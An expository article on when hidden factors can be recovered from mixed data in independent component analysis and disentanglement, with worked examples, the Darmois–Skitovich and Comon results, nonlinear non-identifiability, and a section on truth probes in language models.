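# Identifiability of latent factors in independent component analysis and disentanglement

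## What it means to recover hidden factors from data

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods that treat observed signals as mixtures and try to recover the original signals. Disentanglement is a closely related aim in machine learning, which is to learn, from raw data such as images, a representation whose coordinates match the separate things that vary in the data. Both assume that an unknown mixing function f turns hidden variables, the latent factors s = (s₁, …, sₙ), into the observed data x = f(s). The goal is to recover s from many samples of x alone.

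Neuroscientists use ICA to separate sources of brain activity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small demonstration in which ICA extracts four source signals from four measured signals that look like noise.

The observer must recover s from x without knowing f. For any invertible function g, the factors g(s) and the mixing function f∘g⁻¹ produce exactly the same x as s and f. Recovery is therefore possible only if further assumptions, such as statistically independent factors or a linear f, rule out most choices of g. Identifiability theory determines which choices remain under given assumptions.

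### When data fix a parameter

A statistical model, in this theory, is a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of the parameters. The model is identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution of observable data:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is identifiable if the map from its parameters to data distributions is injective, or one-to-one. In the model x = f(s), the parameters are the mixing function f and the distribution of the factors s.

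Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a coin. Suppose first that a real coin lands heads with probability p. The long-run share of heads is p, so different values of p give different data, and the model is identifiable. Now suppose that the "coin" is a computer program. It draws a hidden number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is zero or more and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so it depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 2 prints heads about 69 per cent of the time, and so does a program with μ = 5 and σ = 10.

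More tosses do not help. After a million of them, an observer knows the ratio to within about a thousandth but still cannot determine the size of μ. A cleverer algorithm would not help either, because identifiability depends on the model, not the fitting method. A maximum-likelihood routine will return a pair (μ, σ) that depends on where the search began. A Bayesian analysis will favour some pairs with the same ratio over others, but only because of the prior. Assuming that σ = 1 makes the model identifiable, but no number of tosses could show that assumption to be wrong.

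Modern generative models have the same problem. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that generates data from latent variables and learns by matching the distribution of the observed data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that even a perfect match guarantees only that the model's distribution of x is correct. The rest of what the network has learned, including which latent values go with which image, is in their words "generally, quite meaningless". For instance, if the factors are Gaussian with equal variances, rotating them and undoing the rotation in the mixing function leaves the data distribution unchanged.

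Taken literally, the definition is too strict for neural networks. The simplest reason, given in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. That ambiguity is harmless, so the useful question is how large a set of solutions the data leave open, and whether the differences within that set matter.

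### Degrees of recovery

Theorists describe the remaining freedom, called the indeterminacy, by the class of functions that could map the true factors to the recovered ones. For example, a set of photographs might show a single lamp in a dark room. The first factor, s₁, is the lamp's distance from the left wall in metres, and the second, s₂, is its brightness on some positive scale. The table shows what a method might return for two photographs that differ only in the lamp's position, under four kinds of guarantee. The formulas in each row are examples, and the data would also fit many others.

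| Guarantee | Recovered pair, for example | Lamp at 1 m, brightness 2 | Lamp at 2 m, brightness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | (s₁ + s₂², s₁ + s₂ + s₂²) | (5, 7) | (6, 8) |
| Linear | (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) | (3, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Component-wise | (s₂², 1/s₁) | (4, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Permutation and scaling | (−3s₂, 2s₁) | (−6, 2) | (−6, 4) |

Block identifiability is the weakest of these. The recovered pair may be any smooth function of the true pair that has a smooth inverse, so it retains both position and brightness, but each recovered variable may depend on both. The guarantee does separate the block from other factors. If the photographs also varied in the colour of the wall, the recovered pair would contain all the information about the lamp and none about the wall.

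Under linear identifiability, the recovered factors equal the true factors multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. Under component-wise identifiability, each recovered coordinate is an unknown invertible function of one true factor, and the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Recovery up to permutation and scaling leaves only the order, sign and unit of measurement of the factors undetermined, though some definitions also allow a constant shift. This is about the most that can be recovered, since nothing in a photograph, for example, determines whether distance should be measured from left to right or from right to left.

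*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) proves that the four kinds of recovery in the table are ordered as a diamond. Recovery up to permutation and scaling is at the top and implies both linear and component-wise recovery, each of which implies block recovery. Linear and component-wise recovery do not imply each other, because a linear map may mix the factors and a component-wise map may bend each axis. If a recovery is both linear and component-wise, its matrix has a single non-zero entry in each row, so it recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling. According to the paper, a method's place in the diamond depends mostly on the strength of the assumptions about the data, and much less on the choice of algorithm.

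The diamond also gives a fairly exact meaning to "disentanglement", a term that Hyvärinen and colleagues call vague. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, concede that no formal definition is generally accepted, and state the common intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one coordinate of the representation. In the table, moving the lamp changes both numbers in the first two rows, so those representations are entangled, and only one number in the last two, which are disentangled. *From Core to Detail* (2026) similarly allows the coordinates to be reordered and an invertible function to be applied to each one separately, which is the freedom that component-wise recovery leaves. Disentanglement is a property of one representation, whereas identifiability is a property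 of a model, so a method with no guarantee may return a disentangled representation by luck, and its user would have no way of knowing. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, still describe the question of when the guarantee holds as not fully understood.

How much does it matter that a linear guarantee leaves the factors mixed? For prediction, hardly at all. Roeder and colleagues chose this level of recovery on purpose, because the models they study separate classes with flat boundaries, and an invertible matrix turns one flat boundary into another. Suppose someone wants to sort the photographs by whether the lamp is more than 1.5 metres from the wall. On the true factors the rule is s₁ > 1.5. On the linear row of the table, s₁ is half the sum of the two recovered coordinates, so the rule becomes "the sum exceeds 3". The first photograph gives 2 and the second gives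 4, and the rule sorts both correctly. A classifier trained on labelled photographs would find these weights without anyone knowing the matrix. (A penalty on large weights spoils the exact equivalence, since the matrix changes their size.)

Neither coordinate is the brightness, because both change when the lamp moves and both change when it brightens. Without labels, the observer cannot work out which combination of the two gives the brightness. That would require knowing the matrix, which the data do not determine, since a world whose real factors were the sum and the difference would have produced the same photographs. This indeterminacy does not harm a classifier, but it makes it impossible to name a factor. Hyvärinen and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A doctor who wants to use a single component as a biomarker clearly needs identifiability, but they admit that its value for features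 that only feed a later classifier has not yet been conclusively shown.

### Agreement between fits, agreement with the world

Roeder and colleagues wanted reproducibility, meaning that a network retrained from a different random start would learn the same representation up to a linear transformation. This is useful, but it is weaker than recovering the factors that generated the data, and the two are easy to confuse. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties separately. A model is *statistically* identifiable if any two optimal fits agree, up to a permitted class of transformations and a small error ε. It is *structurally* identifiable if every optimal fit agrees with the factors that generated the data, again up to a permitted transformation and a small error.

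Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least for well-behaved classes of transformations, because fits that all match the same target must roughly match one another. The converse is false, as principal component analysis shows. This method finds the directions along which data vary most. If the variances along those directions differ, two large samples of the same data give nearly the same directions, up to sign. But the directions need not correspond to hidden factors such as the position or brightness of a lamp, and each may be a mixture of several factors.

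Nelson and colleagues measured the first kind of agreement in ResNet-18, an image classifier, by training the same architecture twice on the same data and finding the transformation that best mapped one network's representation onto the other's. The average error was 0.382 of the diameter of the representation space when they allowed only a reordering of the coordinates, 0.206 when they also allowed a rotation, and 0.175 when they allowed any linear map. So a good part of the disagreement between the two networks was only a change of axes. The comparison does not involve the true factors behind the photographs, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers can test structural claims directly only on data they generated themselves, typically computer-drawn images. For other data, the claims are only as reliable as the assumptions about how the data arose.

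### Truth as a hidden factor

Language models are a case where the goal is to name the factor. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how these models compute. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through many layers in sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector at the last layer. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability. An activation is one of these vectors, taken at a particular layer and token. It usually has thousands of entries, and anyone with access to the model's weights can record it exactly.

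A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that takes only an activation as input and outputs some property of the text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It collects true and false statements, records the activation at the final token of each, subtracts the mean, and fits a logistic regression on 70 per cent of the statements, keeping the rest for testing. The regression gives a direction w in activation space, and the sign of w·x classifies a statement with mean-subtracted activation x as true or false. Probes of this kind depend on labels, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines a truthfulness probe as one derived from the model's internal states on labelled statements.

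A truth feature is a function of the activations that tracks truth. Someone searching for one without labels treats the activation as x and assumes that activations arise from latent factors and that truth is one of them, alongside others such as topic, language and tone. The searcher then has to find the truth factor from the activations alone and know that it is the right one. Labels would make a linear indeterminacy harmless, as they did with the lamp. Without them, the searcher needs some property that truth has and other features lack. Herrmann and Levinstein consider logical coherence, the property that a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts, and find that too many other features share it, such as "most Westerners believe this sentence".

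"Truth" here can mean either that a statement is true or that the model represents it as true, and the two can differ. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label this sentence false, but if Bissau never came up in training, the model may have no knowledge of whether it is true. They therefore count a statement as true for the model only if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, as false if that knowledge supports the negation above the threshold, and as neither if both fall short. They argue that a probe trained on human-written labels, which follow human knowledge, may pick up the labelling choices instead of the model's own state.

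Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a model has an internal representation of truth if it can tag a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write. They require use, not just correlation, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, repeats the related warning that a probe can learn the task by itself without revealing what the activations encode.

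What a model writes can also differ from what probes of its internal state measure. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model answered questions about its identity in character 98 per cent of the time. They then used probes to score falsehoods that the figure would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The fine-tuning raised those scores by only 0.05. A different kind of training, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, so training can change the internal signal. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a sentence is to appear in text, rather than belief.

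A model almost certainly represents "Paris is in France" as true, so sentences like it, however many are used, can't show whether a feature tracks what is true or what the model represents as true. Only sentences that the model gets wrong can distinguish the two. But human labels for those sentences record only what is true, and the search was meant to discover what the model represents as true.

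## Linear mixtures: why non-Gaussian factors can be separated

Recovery is best understood when the mixing function is a matrix. That case is older than ICA. Factor analysis, which statisticians developed to explain many measurements by a few hidden causes, uses the model

x = As + n,

where s holds uncorrelated Gaussian factors with variance one, A is an unknown matrix and n is noise. A psychologist might take x to be a pupil's marks on several tests and s to be the abilities behind them. The entries of A then show how much each ability contributes to each test, and they are usually what the psychologist wants to know.

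### Why Gaussian factors rotate

If there is no noise, A is square, and the factors s are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, then the data As are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance AAᵀ. The distribution of a zero-mean Gaussian vector depends only on its covariance. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, for which QQᵀ = I), replacing A by AQ leaves the covariance unchanged, because AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The corresponding factors, Qᵀs, are also independent Gaussians with variance one. Every such Q therefore gives another solution that fits the data equally well, a problem that Hyvärinen and colleagues call the factor rotation indeterminacy.

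Counting parameters gives the same answer. The covariance matrix of ten tests has 55 distinct entries, and A has 100. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to describe a rotation in ten dimensions.

A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian factors with unit variance is round and has no preferred axes, because their density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Suppose s₁ is verbal ability and s₂ is numerical ability. One psychologist might report these two factors, while another might report a general ability, (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and a leaning towards words over numbers, (s₁ − s₂)/√2. If the abilities are Gaussian, test marks cannot show which account is correct, however many are collected.

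### What Darmois, Skitovich and Comon proved

Rotating independent factors generally makes them dependent if they are not Gaussian. Suppose x = As, where A is square and invertible and the factors in s are independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Then the distribution of x determines A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns. Inverting A therefore recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling, the strongest of the four guarantees in the earlier table.

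Engineers were separating signals before they had this theorem. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) recounts that Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that it could be done, when little was known about why such methods worked. Pierre Comon explained why in the early 1990s, using a result that Darmois and Skitovich had each published independently in 1953.

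The Darmois-Skitovich theorem concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables, v = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and w = b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ. If v and w are independent, then every sᵢ that has a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. Sums that share Gaussian variables can still be independent because those variables' contributions to the covariance of v and w can cancel.

Its proof works with the characteristic function E[exp(ius)], a transform that turns sums of independent variables into products. After taking logarithms, the independence of v and w becomes an equation between functions of one variable:

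ψ_v(u) + ψ_w(r) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(aᵢu + bᵢr).

The left side has no term that combines u and r. If no two factors have proportional weights, only polynomials ψᵢ can satisfy the equation. Factors with proportional weights need a separate step. Marcinkiewicz had already proved that a variable whose log characteristic function is a polynomial must be Gaussian or constant, which completes the argument.

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, used this fact about Gaussians to prove that the factors can be separated. Suppose a matrix W makes the coordinates of y = Wx independent. Then y = Ms with M = WA, and we need to show that M does not mix the factors. If column i of M has two non-zero entries, sᵢ appears in two independent outputs, so it is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. M cannot have exactly one such column. When all variances are scaled to one, M is orthogonal,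 so if every other column lies along a coordinate axis, the last must lie along the remaining axis. If M mixes the factors, it therefore has at least two such columns, which requires at least two Gaussian factors, but Comon's theorem allows at most one.

The argument uses only two outputs at a time, so it is enough for the outputs to be independent in pairs, as Pavan and Miranda point out. This is much easier to check than joint independence. The limit of one Gaussian factor cannot be relaxed, because two Gaussian factors can rotate into each other as the psychologists' abilities did. If there are several Gaussian factors, they can't be separated from each other, but the non-Gaussian factors can still be recovered.

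### A proof by eigenvalues

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter but less general proof that avoids the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. It begins by whitening the data, which means multiplying them by a matrix that makes their covariance the identity. This matrix can be computed from the covariance of the data alone. Since the factors also have identity covariance, the remaining mixing matrix must be orthogonal. After whitening, the only unknown is this rotation, which factor analysis could not determine because it uses only covariances.

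Now suppose that y = Ms has independent coordinates, where M is orthogonal. The aim is to show that M only reorders the factors and changes signs. Because s = Mᵀy and a rotation does not stretch space, the log-density of y is

log p(y) = Σᵢ log pᵢ((Mᵀy)ᵢ),

where pᵢ is the density of factor i. The coordinates of y are independent, so log p(y) is also a sum of separate functions of y₁, y₂ and so on. Differentiating such a sum first by one coordinate and then by a different one gives zero. Applied to the formula above, this means that for every k ≠ l

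Σᵢ MₖᵢMₗᵢdᵢ = 0, where dᵢ = (log pᵢ)″(sᵢ).

Together, these equations imply that MDMᵀ is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ. This is an eigenvalue decomposition, so the columns of M are eigenvectors of MDMᵀ and the dᵢ are its eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues all differ, the eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix can only be the coordinate axes, up to sign. M can therefore only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, as required.

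We still need a point s at which the dᵢ all differ. The second derivative of a log-density is constant only for a Gaussian, whose log-density is a parabola. For any other factor it varies, and if it varies continuously, it takes every value in some interval, so we can choose s to give each factor a different value. This still works if one factor is Gaussian, because with variance one its dᵢ is always −1, and we can choose values other than −1 for the rest.

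For two factors and a rotation by an angle t, this reduces to (d₁ − d₂) sin t cos t = 0. If d₁ and d₂ differ anywhere, t must be a multiple of 90 degrees. If both factors are Gaussian, d₁ − d₂ is zero everywhere, and every angle satisfies the equation.

The proof assumes that the factors have finite variance and that their log-densities have continuous second derivatives. The second assumption excludes coin tosses, which have no density; uniform variables, whose density drops to zero; and Laplace variables, which are often used to model signals that are mostly near zero and whose density has a kink at its peak. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the same argument works with characteristic functions in place of densities, which covers all three cases. For a fair coin with values ±1, the characteristic function is cos u, and the second derivative of its logarithm is −1/cos² u. This equals −1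 at u = 0 and −2 at u = π/4, so two coins are enough to give two distinct eigenvalues. An earlier paper, *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, also used second derivatives of the log-density to prove linear separability directly.

### Two coins

Two independent fair coins, s₁ and s₂, each with values +1 and −1, illustrate what a method for separating factors can look for. Their four outcomes are the corners of a square. The last two columns of the table give each corner's projections onto the square's diagonals. These projections are the factors rotated by 45 degrees.

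| s₁ | s₂ | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | (s₂ − s₁)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

In every row one of the two projections is zero, so their product is always zero. Since both have mean zero, they are uncorrelated. Each also has variance one, like the coins themselves, so principal component analysis, which uses only variances and covariances, cannot distinguish the rotated pair from the original. But the rotated pair is dependent. Each projection is zero half the time, so if they were independent, both would be zero a quarter of the time, and this never happens.

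A single number per direction is enough to detect the difference. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a fair coin, the lowest value any variable can have. When independent variables with variance one are added with weights whose squares sum to one, each contributes its own excess kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight. The projection at angle t, cos t · s₁ + sin t · s₂, therefore has excess kurtosis

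−2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

The kurtosis is −2 at 0 degrees, −1.25 at 30 degrees, −1 at 45 degrees and −2 again at 90 degrees, where the projection is the second coin. The value at 45 degrees agrees with the table: the fourth power of either diagonal projection is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 2, and 2 − 3 = −1. Someone who whitens a mixture of two coins and then rotates the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible will recover both coins. With two Gaussians, the kurtosis is zero at every angle, so this search cannot identify the original axes.

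Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that this works for any number of independent factors with variance one. The excess kurtosis of a mixture is never further from zero than that of the most extreme factor, and it is equally far only when the mixture consists of one such factor alone. The usual intuition comes from the central limit theorem. Sums of many independent variables look increasingly Gaussian, so the least Gaussian direction should be an unmixed one. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* gives a more exact link between making outputs independent and making them non-Gaussian. For any linear transformation, it splits the mutual information of the outputs, the standard measure of their dependence, into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity. Whitening removes the correlation term, and reducing the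 remaining dependence then means making the individual outputs less Gaussian.

Kurtosis is only one measure of non-Gaussianity, and it can fail to detect it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis is zero, although it is clearly not Gaussian. With two such factors, kurtosis is the same in every direction, so the search fails even though the factors are identifiable by the theorem. A measure based on sixth powers would succeed here. At variance one, the mean sixth power is 9 in the direction of a true factor and 13.5 at 45 degrees to it, compared with 15 for a Gaussian.

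### When the premises fail

Independence is the assumption that most often looks doubtful. Suppose the hidden factors are the day's temperature, s₁, and the demand for ice cream, s₂ = s₁ + e, where e is everything else that affects demand and is independent of s₁. The observed data are a linear mixture of s₁ and s₂, so they are also a linear mixture of s₁ and e. If at most one of s₁ and e is Gaussian, ICA recovers those two factors rather than demand. It cannot return two correlated factors, because whitening makes its outputs uncorrelated.

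LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), a method of causal discovery, treats the independent components as the separate disturbances acting on each observed variable. It also assumes that there are no causal cycles. Forré shows that, with this extra assumption, the data determine which disturbance belongs to which variable and on what scale, whereas independent component analysis usually leaves the order and scale of the components undetermined.

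A milder failure occurs when the factors form groups that are independent of one another, but the factors within each group are dependent. The theory then guarantees only block identifiability, meaning that the groups can be separated but the factors within each group may remain linearly mixed.

The data may also not be a linear mixture of independent factors at all. Suppose two coins, each scored as 1 or −1, never both land on −1, and the other three outcomes are equally likely. Two independent non-constant variables have at least four joint outcomes, and an invertible matrix cannot turn three points into four, so no invertible linear transformation of these data has independent coordinates. An ICA program will still return two components, and its user has to test whether they are independent.

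When there are more factors than measurements, known as the overcomplete case, recovering A and recovering the factors are different problems. Take three coins, each either +1 or −1, and two measurements, x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃. When both measurements are zero, which happens a quarter of the time, the coins may be (+1, +1, −1) or (−1, −1, +1), and knowing A exactly does not help to decide between them. With continuous factors in place of the coins, every observation leaves a line of possible values unless the factors' distributions restrict them.

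The matrix itself often survives. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, recall that if no factor is Gaussian, the data determine A as long as no two of its columns are parallel. Their own contribution is the case of a single Gaussian factor, which is harmless when A is square but not always here. They give an example that one can check by hand. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent exponential variables, let g₁ and g₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and observe

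x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂.

One valid set of three independent factors is e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂. Another is e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂, where the first factor has a Gaussian part instead of the second. Both sets produce identical data, although the third factor, which is Gaussian, enters the two measurements with weights 1 and 1 in the first set and 1 and 2 in the second.

Wang and Seigal show that such trades are possible exactly when some linear combination of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, built from the columns of A, equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not parallel to any column. For a typical matrix A with I measurements, this cannot happen if there are at most I(I − 1)/2 factors. Ten measurements can therefore determine the mixing weights of 45 factors, one of them Gaussian, but not the factors' values on any one occasion.

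Forré proves that if the noise is Gaussian and independent of the factors, the columns of A for non-Gaussian factors are still identifiable, even when the noise is correlated across measurements. But the data may not determine how much of the Gaussian spread comes from the noise and how much from the factors. For example, a two-valued factor observed with Gaussian noise can have the same distribution as a factor observed without noise that is itself the sum of a two-valued variable and an independent Gaussian one. The data do determine this if A has full column rank and no factor is assumed to contain an independent Gaussian part. Bounded factors and Laplace-distributed factors contain no such part.

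Even then, the result concerns the factors' distributions and does not guarantee that their values can be recovered from each observation. If a fair coin has value +1 or −1 and the Gaussian noise added to it has variance one, an observation of 0.5 means that the coin was +1 with a probability of about 73 per cent, and further theory cannot remove that uncertainty. Non-Gaussian noise that enters each measurement separately adds one factor per measurement, which leads back to the overcomplete case, where there are more factors than measurements.

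Noise also makes the data look more Gaussian. For example, adding Gaussian noise of variance one to a fair coin with values ±1 moves the excess kurtosis from −2 to −0.5. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the distribution of x is known exactly, so any departure from a Gaussian is enough. With a finite sample, however, the size of the departure matters a great deal.

Suppose two factors each follow a Student t distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, which is very hard to tell from a Gaussian on a graph. Each factor has an excess kurtosis of 0.1, and a projection at 45 degrees to them has 0.05. The standard error of excess kurtosis estimated from N nearly Gaussian samples is roughly √(24/N). With 1,000 samples that is about 0.15, three times the difference the search has to detect. Reducing the error to the size of that difference takes nearly 10,000 samples, and being reasonably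 sure of the angle takes several times more. With fewer samples the program will still report a rotation, but it will be due to chance, and a second dataset from the same source will probably give a different one. Better measures than kurtosis can reduce the number of samples needed, but that number grows without limit as the factors approach Gaussians.

### Using the order of the samples

The discussion so far has not used the order of the samples. In a recording, that order can help separate factors even when all of them are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two ways to do this, using either autocorrelation or variance that changes over time. The signal-processing researcher Jean-François Cardoso counted these two, together with non-Gaussianity, as the "three easy routes" to linear ICA.

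Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with its own past. For example, s₁ might drift slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, while s₂ varies almost unpredictably, with a correlation of 0.1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves the two outputs uncorrelated at any single moment. But the covariance between one output now and the other a moment earlier is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, whereas for the true factors it is zero. In general, the covariance of the whitened data with their own previous values has the form MRMᵀ, where R is a diagonal matrix of the factors' autocorrelations. This is the same eigenvalue decomposition as before, with autocorrelations in place of second derivatives, and it determines M if the autocorrelations differ.

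Changes in variance can separate the factors in much the same way. Suppose that both factors have variance 1 in the first half of a recording, and that the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second half. Whitening based on the first half recovers the factors up to an unknown rotation. In the second half, outputs rotated 45 degrees from the true axes have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and the covariance is zero only when the outputs align with the true axes. If both variances had risen to 4, the outputs would have been uncorrelated at every rotation, so the second half would not have helped identify the right one.

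According to *Independent Vector Analysis* (2013), linear separation of independent signals fails exactly when two of them are Gaussian and the covariance matrix of one across all the sampled times is a multiple of the other's. For example, two slow Gaussian signals with the same autocorrelations at every lag could not be separated, nor could two Gaussian signals that always grow louder and quieter in the same proportion.

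*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) likewise treats time correlation and nonstationarity as departures from Gaussian, independently drawn data that make the linear model identifiable. Both routes require the observer to know when each sample was taken, but not to know the autocorrelations or variances beforehand. Shuffling the recording destroys the autocorrelations. In the example with changing variance, a search for non-Gaussian directions could still find s₁ after shuffling, because its values pooled over the two halves have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

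## Nonlinear mixtures: why independence is not enough

The guarantees of linear ICA hold because the mixing function is a matrix, but many mixtures are nonlinear. A camera image, for instance, is not a weighted sum of a lamp's position and brightness. If f can be any smooth invertible function, finding statistically independent outputs is not enough to recover the factors, because such outputs always exist and most of them mix the factors. Darmois, whose name is on the theorem behind linear separation, found this in 1952.

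### The Darmois construction

In a large population, height and weight are dependent, since taller people tend to weigh more. We can replace each person's weight with its rank among people of the same height, on a scale from 0 to 1. At every height the ranks are spread evenly over that scale, so rank is independent of height. No information is lost, because height and rank together determine weight. Height and this rank are therefore two independent factors that account for the data perfectly, but so are weight and the rank of a person's height among people of the same weight.

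For two observed variables with a joint density, the construction is

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

the conditional distribution function of x₂ given x₁. A continuous variable put through its own distribution function is uniform on [0, 1]. So z is uniform at every value of x₁, which makes it independent of x₁. At a fixed x₁ it also increases with x₂, so the step from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, z) is invertible.

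The choice of x₁ as the first factor was arbitrary. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, one can first change coordinates so that some mixture h(x₁, x₂) replaces x₁, and then construct z from there, so any such mixture can pass as an independent factor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that each observed variable would then itself count as a factor. With more than two variables, one ranks each variable among the cases that agree on all the earlier ones, and changing the order of the variables usually gives different factors.

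A small example makes it possible to compare the false factors with the true ones. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. The data fill the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 evenly. At a given x₁, then, x₂ is uniform between −(2 − |x₁|) and 2 − |x₁|, and

z = (x₂ + 2 − |x₁|) / (2(2 − |x₁|)).

If s = (0.5, 0.1), then x = (0.6, 0.4) and z = 1.8/2.8, or about 0.643.

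The false factors can even have the same distributions as the true ones. Let y₂ = 2z − 1, which is uniform on [−1, 1]. The variable x₁ has a triangular density, but applying its distribution function and rescaling gives a variable y₁ that is also uniform on [−1, 1].

| True factors (s₁, s₂) | Data (x₁, x₂) | False factors (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.51, 0.29) |
| (0.5, −0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.19, 0.44) |
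| (0.1, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.51, −0.29) |

Only s₂ changes between the first and second rows, but both false factors change. Between the first and third rows, the true factors swap values, and y₁ stays the same because it depends only on their sum. The false factors are entangled, but they fill the same square as evenly as the true factors do, and their own mixing function maps that square to the same diamond of data.

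Requiring smoothness would exclude this solution, because the |x₁| in the formula for z creates a crease at x₁ = 0, but other false solutions are smooth. Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who generalised the Darmois construction in 1999, also gave a smooth family, which Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) restate in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. Each map in this family rotates the points of the square around the centre by an angle that depends only on their distance from the centre and fades smoothly to zero before the edge. Each thin ring rotates as a whole, so the points stay evenly spread, but the rotation mixes the two coordinates of every point it moves. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a guide to his own papers, Hyvärinen sums up the 1999 result by calling the solution "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure.

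### Why non-Gaussian factors no longer help

In the linear case, a matrix can only scale factors and add them, so the shape of an output's distribution helps show whether the output is a single factor or a sum of several. A nonlinear function can give a variable a distribution of any shape, so the shape no longer distinguishes the two.

The clearest demonstration first converts the factors to Gaussians. Passing each factor through its own distribution function and then through the inverse of the Gaussian one gives two independent standard Gaussians. We can rotate these without changing their joint distribution, then undo the conversion. With the uniform factors above, (0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.67, 0.13) on the Gaussian scale, a 45-degree rotation takes it to (0.57, −0.39), and undoing the conversion gives (0.43, −0.30). Applied to every point, this procedure mixes the factors but still fills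 the square evenly. The rotation problem of factor analysis therefore also arises for factors with any continuous distribution, even if we know each factor's distribution exactly.

The eigenvalue proof for linear mixtures does not extend to nonlinear ones because it relies on the fact that a rotation does not stretch space. A curved map stretches space by different amounts in different places, which adds a term log |det J| to the log-density of the outputs, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's partial derivatives. That term can cancel the cross-derivatives that the linear proof uses to detect a wrong rotation.

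Linear ICA also has a safeguard, because outputs that stay dependent show that the model is wrong. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* notes that the Darmois construction yields independent outputs even when the true factors are dependent. Given temperature and ice cream sales, it would return temperature and the rank of each sales figure among those at the same temperature, regardless of what produced the data. Finding independent outputs with a nonlinear method is therefore not evidence that the hidden factors are independent.

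### The premises

The impossibility argument is valid, so anyone who wants to recover factors from nonlinear mixtures has to give up one of its premises.

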